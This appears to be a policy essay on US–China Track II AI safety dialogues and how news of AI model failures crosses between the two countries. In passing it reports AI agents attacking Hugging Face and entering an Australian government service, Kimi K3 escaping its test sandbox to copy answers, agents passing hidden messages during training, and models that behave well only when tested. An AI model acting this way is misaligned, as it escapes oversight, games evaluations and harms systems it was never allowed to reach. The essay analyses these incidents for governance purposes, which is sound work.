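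How much GLM-5.2 helped is disputed. Hugging Face's notice describes using the model to analyse the attack logs, and one of the company's managers later told CNBC that it had also helped to contain the attack quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both August reports and saw no evidence that open models had helped much with defence during the attack. The notice seems the most reliable account, because the company wrote it within days, before the story became a matter of national pride.

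Z.ai, whose model read the attack logs, had a direct connection with one of these dialogues because its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. But Z.ai learned nothing from the incident, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and none of the attack data reached Z.ai.

### Was it discussed in Shanghai or Beijing?

No public account seems to show that participants discussed the attack at the unofficial meetings held in China that summer. In the September NPR story that KPBS republished, Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, said she had taken part in several "very substantive" Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing and had heard "a sense of shared vulnerability". She did not mention Hugging Face. Concordia AI held a forum on the safety of frontier models and agents during the Shanghai conference, with Yoshua Bengio and Zhou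 Bowen among the speakers. The themes it advertised from the event in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, were open-weight models, self-improving AI systems, and global governance.

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society was also in Shanghai and describes his conversations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He found that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as obeying the rules and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He thought proposals about it were unlikely to make much progress. At a session on cooperation, however, he heard a case for a common classification of incidents, a shared format for reports and agreed thresholds for sorting them. These would have been useful that week, but he doesn't mention the attack either.

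Such meetings are confidential, so none of this is strong evidence that people avoided the subject. It would be odd if nobody at a meeting in August had brought up the most talked-about AI incident of the month. But anyone who did was probably discussing what they had read.

The clearest sign that a dialogue's organisers took an interest in the attack came on 3 September from Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she used the attack to argue that the two countries need to cooperate when models fail unexpectedly. She proposed that the relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI. Three weeks later, the two governments announced their incident channel. Everything she wrote about the attack was already public, and in her account the Chinese model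 helped contain it. If she had learned anything privately from American colleagues, she kept it confidential, as the rules require.

She also complained that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some worry taking part could affect their future travel. This makes an engineer with first-hand knowledge less likely to attend.

### Slow news between friends

Delays in 2026 also had causes other than rivalry. OpenAI learned only in August that one of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare statistics service in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after finding out and at least ten weeks after the event.

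Australia is a close ally of the United States and had no obvious quarrel with OpenAI. The delay may have had routine causes, such as checking what the agent had reached, consulting lawyers and finding the right office to call. Whatever caused it would probably also delay a warning to Beijing, and political suspicion would add to the delay. It seems unwise to assume that mistrust causes every late warning between the United States and China, or that better relations would prevent them all.

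Companies can be quick when there is a routine to follow. OpenAI's responders investigated the takeover of the shared software on 5 July and reported the flaw to its maker the next day. Under the security industry's long-standing customs, the maker gets the details privately and repairs the product, and the public hears later. There was less of a routine for a test that had gone wrong. On 3 August, Britain's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about an incident in one of the institute's own tests, and OpenAI then promised to work out clearer notification procedures with outside testers.

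### The report of a backdoor in Claude

A prompt report of a failure can also make matters worse. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She does not say whether the finding was correct.

A backdoor is usually a secret way into software that somebody built on purpose, so calling a flaw a backdoor accuses its maker of wrongdoing. A maker who hears about an accidental flaw can thank the finder and repair it, but one accused of building a backdoor is likely to deny it before looking into the technical details. Alibaba's ban was a reasonable precaution if the finding was right. But it also meant that a large Chinese company dropped an American product in a summer when Washington was considering security reviews of Chinese models and sanctions on their makers. Xiao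 lists the episode among the reciprocal actions that she fears could undermine the official talks.

On 30 August a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster accused the United States of calling cheap, open Chinese models safety threats when they were merely competition. It asked for a scientific definition of a safety threat that both sides could accept. That request is fair, and it applies equally to the report about Claude.

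This looks like a good case for Track II. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has attended IDAIS meetings with staff of CAICT, the Chinese institute that does much of the country's AI testing. He could ask them what the database's operators had found, and whether they had any evidence of intent. The CAICT staff may not know, since another body runs the database, but they would probably know whom to ask. There is no public sign that anyone has asked them.

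### Chinese failures reached the West by other routes

No known public account describes the opposite case, in which a Chinese developer or scientist uses a dialogue to tell Westerners about a Chinese model's failure. Confidentiality could hide an example here too, but the failures of Chinese models that are known abroad became known through other channels.

The best example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's notice. About three weeks later, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that the model had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and copied the answers to its test from a public website. It did not attack anyone. The news came from Frontier Security, the outside firm testing the model. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart also tested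 Kimi K3's hacking abilities themselves, working together (CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Other findings are published as ordinary research, which anyone can read without going to a meeting. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese papers that measure how readily AI agents copy themselves, which is one of the IDAIS scientists' red lines.

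Foreigners can download many Chinese models and look for faults themselves, but the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack never left OpenAI, so Chinese evaluators had to rely on what the company chose to publish. On this evidence, China has more to gain than the United States from a channel for news of private failures. American participants should expect Chinese colleagues to ask more questions than they answer, which need not be a sign of bad faith.

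Foreign testers cannot examine a Chinese model before its release, and in July the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. By late October China had introduced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. If Chinese companies did stop releasing their best models abroad, Western governments would lose much of their ability to find faults in those models themselves, and would depend more on people in China being willing to disclose them.

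## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Chinese evaluators and American officials have several channels for asking why an AI system from the other country misbehaved. The table compares these channels on the five questions. It is based on public accounts, so it would not include warnings passed on privately.

| Channel | Does anyone present know? | May they tell? | Will they be believed? | Can it reach someone able to act? | Will it arrive in time? |
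|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War and later nuclear contacts | Yes, at the weapons laboratories | Only if their governments allow it | Proposals yes, factual claims less so | Yes, sometimes heads of government | Weeks for a proposal, years for safety work |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Rarely | Former officials can speak fairly freely, except about secrets | Often, after years of acquaintance | Yes, in both capitals | Not at the meetings, perhaps by telephone |
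| IDAIS | Sometimes, through a few company scientists | Only with an employer's permission | Yes, on published science | Yes in China, less clearly in the United States | No, the meetings are months apart |
| Biosecurity dialogues | Unclear | In general terms only | With difficulty, because the details are dangerous | Through participants' own contacts | No |
| Biosecurity evaluators' group | Very likely | Only what is already public | Yes, on test methods | Probably developers, less clearly governments | No |
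| Government incident channel | Only if companies report to officials | Yes, if officials approve | Yes, if the recipient can see the damage | Yes | Possibly, but it has no known use so far |
| Companies' security teams | Yes | Usually, about an attack in progress | Yes, if each side can check the evidence | Yes, they can act themselves | Within days |
| Published reports | Yes | Yes, once the company agrees | Yes, especially if outsiders have checked | Anyone who reads them | After three days to ten weeks in the Hugging Face case |

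The people most likely to know of a failure tend to be the least free to describe it. Evaluators who test models for biological dangers probably know more about undisclosed failures than anyone else in these dialogues, but their group's rules forbid them to mention any. The former officials in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can talk more freely and know whom to contact afterwards, but they mostly learn of failures from the news. Officials in the government channel have plenty of authority but will know only what companies tell them.

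Security teams do best in the table, but the only evidence for them is one exchange between two American companies that already did business together. The nuclear scientists worked for the governments that owned the secrets, an advantage that none of the AI channels has.

### What participants may say

Employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements that only the company can waive. Guest and Williams suggest that companies might be wary of sending employees to Track II meetings in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally.

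Companies are also careful with one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it, even though both companies are American and anyone can already use those models. Chinese organisations can expect less cooperation from American companies. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

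American participants also have to consider the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of technology as well as goods. With some exceptions, the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. The government's online code of regulations (eCFR) lists subscriptions that anyone can buy and libraries open to the public as examples. Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Publicly Available Information*, adds open conferences and unrestricted websites. A related rule exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them (BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau).

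The hosts of a Track II meeting choose who attends, so it is not an open conference, and what an American engineer says there about unpublished work probably does not count as published. That alone does not make the disclosure illegal, because the regulations require a licence only for certain technologies and destinations, and a sentence such as "our agents got out of their test environment last month" is hardly technology at all. A detailed account of how the company then rebuilt its test environment is a harder case, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell the engineer to leave it out.

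The exemption gives a company a reason to publish first and talk afterwards. If it posts a description of a failure on its website, its staff can discuss that description with Chinese colleagues the same day, though they still have to be careful about any details they add.

Chinese participants have to consider two laws that Beijing has recently tightened. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as in defence and diplomacy. It also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers not only state secrets but also other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. That might well include a list of the ways a leading Chinese model can fail, and an engineer has no easy way to find out before sharing it.

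Professors face restrictions as well. *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) describes how, after 2016, Chinese universities tightened the rules on foreign travel and meeting foreigners, and vetted publications more closely. Investigations and dismissals of scholars rose sharply from 2017.

An American company can usually deal with both its own confidentiality rules and the export rules by deciding to publish. A Chinese company that is equally willing to publish may still need the state's permission. This may be one reason why no one is known to have used a dialogue to disclose a Chinese model's failure.

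### How far to believe a report

Researchers would not become credible just because they were allowed to speak. The more often their reports turn out to be false, the less a report should change the listener's mind, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular Chinese model has a serious hidden fault. If it does, there is a 50% chance that somebody at a dialogue will say so, because people may stay quiet out of fear or to protect confidentiality. If it does not, there is still a 5% chance that somebody will report a fault because of a misunderstanding or a rumour.

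Now imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred have the fault, and the official hears about 50 of them. Nine hundred do not, and the official hears false reports about 45. Of 95 reports, 50 are true, so a report should raise the official's belief from 10% to about 53%:

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

If false reports come 40% of the time instead, the official hears 360 of them alongside the same 50 true ones. A report then raises the official's belief to only about 12%, barely above its starting level.

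False reports can be sincere. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee could have sincerely but wrongly denied that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a sincere accusation can also be wrong. But a listener who suspects that a government has told the speaker what to say will assume a rate of false reports closer to 40% than to 5%. American readers, for example, may see the Chinese report of a backdoor in Claude as a countermeasure and give it little weight.

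More openness would not help much by itself. If every real fault led to a report but false reports still came in 40% of cases without a fault, a report would raise an official's estimate from 10% to only about 22%. Silence is not very reassuring either, since with the original numbers it should lower the estimate only to about 5.5%.

A report can still be worth acting on when the reader is only 12% confident that it is true, if the action takes little effort. An engineer in California who hears that a safeguard like hers has failed in Hangzhou should test her own, which she can do in an afternoon. An official considering sanctions should be much more than 53% confident before imposing them.

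### A test that the listener can repeat

The official can judge the report much better if it comes with a test that American engineers can run themselves. Suppose the test shows the fault in 90% of models that have it and in 2% of those that do not. If the engineers reproduce the fault, an official who started at 53% should now be about 98% sure, and one who started at 12% should be about 86% sure. They now nearly agree about the model, even though they disagreed about how far to trust the speaker. If the engineers fail to reproduce the fault, their estimates should instead drop to about 10% and 1%.

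The engineers should not trust the test without checking it, because the sender might have designed one that almost any model fails. They can check it by running it on a few models they know well. A sender who expects this check also has less reason to send a false report.

This works for open-weight models, but a company will not hand a closed model to a rival's engineers. In the essay on proof and promises quoted earlier, Dong argues that recent technology offers a solution. Properly designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can then prove to an outsider that a recorded event took place, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its data. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat.

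With such a record, a company in Shanghai could prove that a specific version of its agent had contacted a forbidden server during a specific task. The American recipient would not have to trust the company, the messenger or the Chinese government about this. Dong thinks cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, and points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other.

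Dong acknowledges that the benchmarks, tools and rules are at an early stage, and that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Governments, Dong adds, would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from.

A model that behaves well only when tested is a serious problem for a company that wants to prove its model safe, since a thousand clean results might mean only that the model had detected the tests. It is a smaller problem for a company that wants to warn others, because one authentic record of a failure shows that the failure can happen. Proof of this kind may therefore be more useful for warnings than for the assurances Dong mainly has in mind. It would still not show how often the failure occurs, or whether the company provoked it by giving the agent a strange instruction. In biology, the record itself might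 be too dangerous to share.

### Two public documents

The people who attend these dialogues also write public reports together. All four founders of IDAIS worked on the two main reports of 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers to it. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February. All four also sat on the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May. Chris Meserole of the Brookings dialogue and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory were on that committee too.

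If the same experts will publish what they know, a private meeting has to offer something more to be worthwhile.

The *International AI Safety Report* is much easier to believe than anything a participant might pass on from a dialogue. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts, and then companies, civil society groups, the senior advisers and a panel of government nominees commented on a consolidated version. A reader can look up the research it cites. It also reaches governments directly, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel.

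The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The list of companies that reviewed the draft includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

The International AI Safety Report is a weak channel for news because it summarises existing research. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. This is an important finding about model failure, but specialists had already read the studies behind it. The report also appears only about once a year, so it cannot give prompt warning of new developments.

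The contributors to the Singapore document are more likely to include people who know of failures first-hand. Among them are employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, all contributing in their individual capacities. No IDAIS statement has had such a list. Two staff members of CAICT, the Chinese institute that tests models, and a member of Britain's AI Security Institute also contributed. Casper and Mindermann count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

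The document calls for more information sharing "even among competitors where needed" and for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, which is the sort of sharing the dialogues have so far not produced. A companion report on AI agents lists ten principles based on developers' accounts of their own practice, including that an agent should have no more access than its task requires and that people should be able to interrupt it. According to the report, developers could have prevented many recent failures with methods they already had. If so, a warning that persuades a company to use a known precaution might do more good than a detailed account of a new fault.

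Neither the announcement of priorities nor the list of principles contains a report of an undisclosed incident. Such a report would have been hard to make. The Singapore meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, just as OpenAI's agents were starting to leave messages for one another in training, and OpenAI's own staff seem to have noticed the messages only about a week later.

### Candour and scrutiny

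Samm Sacks, the expert on Chinese technology, thinks privacy helps Track II discussions. In the NPR story that KPBS republished, she said people can talk more candidly about sensitive matters and "don't feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public".

The best evidence for her view comes from the unofficial dialogue on nuclear strategy that Americans and Chinese held from 2004 to 2019. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020) reports that Chinese participants at first arrived with stilted talking points. After three to five years they had begun to mention that a subject was under review in Beijing, and sometimes described whole policy debates. From the late 2000s they disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Role-play and corridor conversations were especially productive. Officers of the Chinese rocket forces did not attend the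 first few meetings but eventually presented papers.

The Americans would not have learned from a jointly written document that Chinese experts disagreed, because its purpose is to record what everyone accepts. AI dialogues can also reveal disagreements. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in some of them reports being most struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety".

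But the nuclear experts revealed what people in Beijing thought. Candour helps with that kind of information, because a speaker's doubts are worth knowing even if the speaker is wrong. The people in the room may be unable to tell, however, whether a claim that a model failed in a certain way is accurate. Publishing the claim at least lets outsiders correct a mistake, as they did with OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

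Sacks, who has attended such talks, is right that people say more in private. She reports hearing a sense of shared vulnerability, which may well make two governments more willing to cooperate, but engineers cannot use it to fix anything. A private remark about a failure is probably most useful when it leads somebody to run a test or publish a finding that others can check.

### Thirteen experts on what is feasible

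In 2026, Kimmel, the former diplomat, tried to find out which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. He asked his two groups to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5, separately for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given all the ways in which US–China dialogues go wrong. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. He took the topics from a study of promising subjects for such talks and from press coverage.

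Kimmel had only thirteen respondents, whom he found through his own professional contacts and referrals. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in formal dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six came from Track II work on AI safety. In the group of six, a single respondent who changed a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the average by two-thirds of a point, so the results are best read as the views of these particular well-placed people.

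Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the Track II group considered the topics more urgent. They disagreed mainly about whether governments could achieve anything, which the former officials doubted much more.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
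- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The IDAIS scientists and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have worked hardest on loss of control, but it is not among the four. The first three are mostly about misuse. Rivals find misuse easier to discuss, but talks about it are less likely to bring out reports of a model that misbehaved on its own.

Kimmel still wants the governments to talk directly about the incidents they have observed and what they learned from them. He also suggests that the US government invite public comments before the talks, as it did before setting up a new US–China trade board. It could ask companies and researchers what early signs of danger they see in the newest open-weight models. The replies would be public, so Chinese readers would learn from them too.

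### The case against talking

Sceptics in Washington think Beijing gains more than the United States from dialogue. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Critics whom Kimmel describes add that China has little reason to make concessions in direct talks, and that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which Beijing wants in some fields.

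The nuclear dialogue gives critics of unofficial dialogues their best evidence. The US government funded it, hoping it would lead to official talks. The Americans supplied far more information than the Chinese did. After many American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that these were unnecessary because the unofficial dialogue was going so well. When Washington offered an official briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review, the Chinese declined, and Santoro and Gromoll have no doubt that the Chinese expected to get the information elsewhere. After fifteen years, the two governments still had no sustained official dialogue on the subject.

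Sceptics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak for themselves. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says there is "negligible" room for truly independent think tanks there. It finds that even private ones work under political supervision and that think-tank experts often carry Beijing's messages into Track 1.5 meetings. On this view, Americans at a dialogue give their honest opinions to people who are there to deliver a message and report back.

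This is largely true, but less damaging than it sounds. Most of what the Americans told the Chinese in the nuclear dialogue was already in public documents. China published almost nothing comparable, so the little that the Americans heard was hard to get any other way. Santoro and Gromoll conclude that China learned more, but that what the United States learned was more significant. They call the result "win-win", though both took part in the dialogue and Santoro helped to organise it, so they might be inclined to judge it favourably. The former officials Chow interviewed make a similar argument for the AI talks.

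The balance may be different for AI, where news of private failures would probably flow mostly towards China, as the sceptics fear. Whether that harms the United States depends on what the news contains. A warning that prompts a Chinese laboratory to check its test environment makes it less likely that an agent will escape, which could harm Americans too, but a description of how to build a more capable agent would help a competitor.

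Unofficial AI dialogues have not so far delayed official talks in the same way. They were flourishing when Beijing agreed in 2026 to official talks and an incident channel. If the official sessions keep being postponed while the unofficial ones continue, Chinese officials could again argue that the unofficial ones are enough, which would give the sceptics a second example of such a delay.

Some sceptics object mainly to the agreements that dialogue might lead to. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advises Washington to talk but sign nothing. It notes that the Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme straight after signing the treaty banning such weapons, and argues that a country could break an AI agreement just as secretly. The institute does not object to crisis hotlines. Its argument applies to a duty to report incidents,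 since a government could hide one and the other side might never know, but not to voluntary warnings, which commit nobody to anything.

Others fear what Washington would have to concede to get China to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers scepticism about official talks appropriate after Geneva, where the Chinese delegation wanted an end to export controls. It also discusses a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax those controls in return for Chinese promises. Track II participants cannot offer such a deal because they have no authority over export controls.

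The lack of independence is harder to answer, and it is probably best to accept it. Mokry agrees that no expert in China works fully independently of the state, but finds that experts there shape policy as well as repeat it. Their influence depends on how close they are to the party and government and on how much advice the leadership wants at the time. The leadership sought more advice from think tanks from 2015 and less from university scholars from 2016. An American who wants to pass on information should therefore find out where each Chinese participant works and who reads their work. A famous professor may have less influence in Beijing than an obscure analyst at a provincial institute. Mokry studied foreign policy, so the pattern may not hold for AI safety, where officials need technical advice that few people can give.

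The ties that make Chinese participants less credible in Washington can help them reach a ministry at home, though not always. By the mid-2010s several Chinese members of the nuclear dialogue openly favoured official talks, but one of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

The Americans were also able to suspend the dialogue, and did so after China failed to host its rounds in 2018 and 2019 and rocket force officers stayed away from the last meeting in Hawaii. Academics from the two countries still met in Beijing that autumn.
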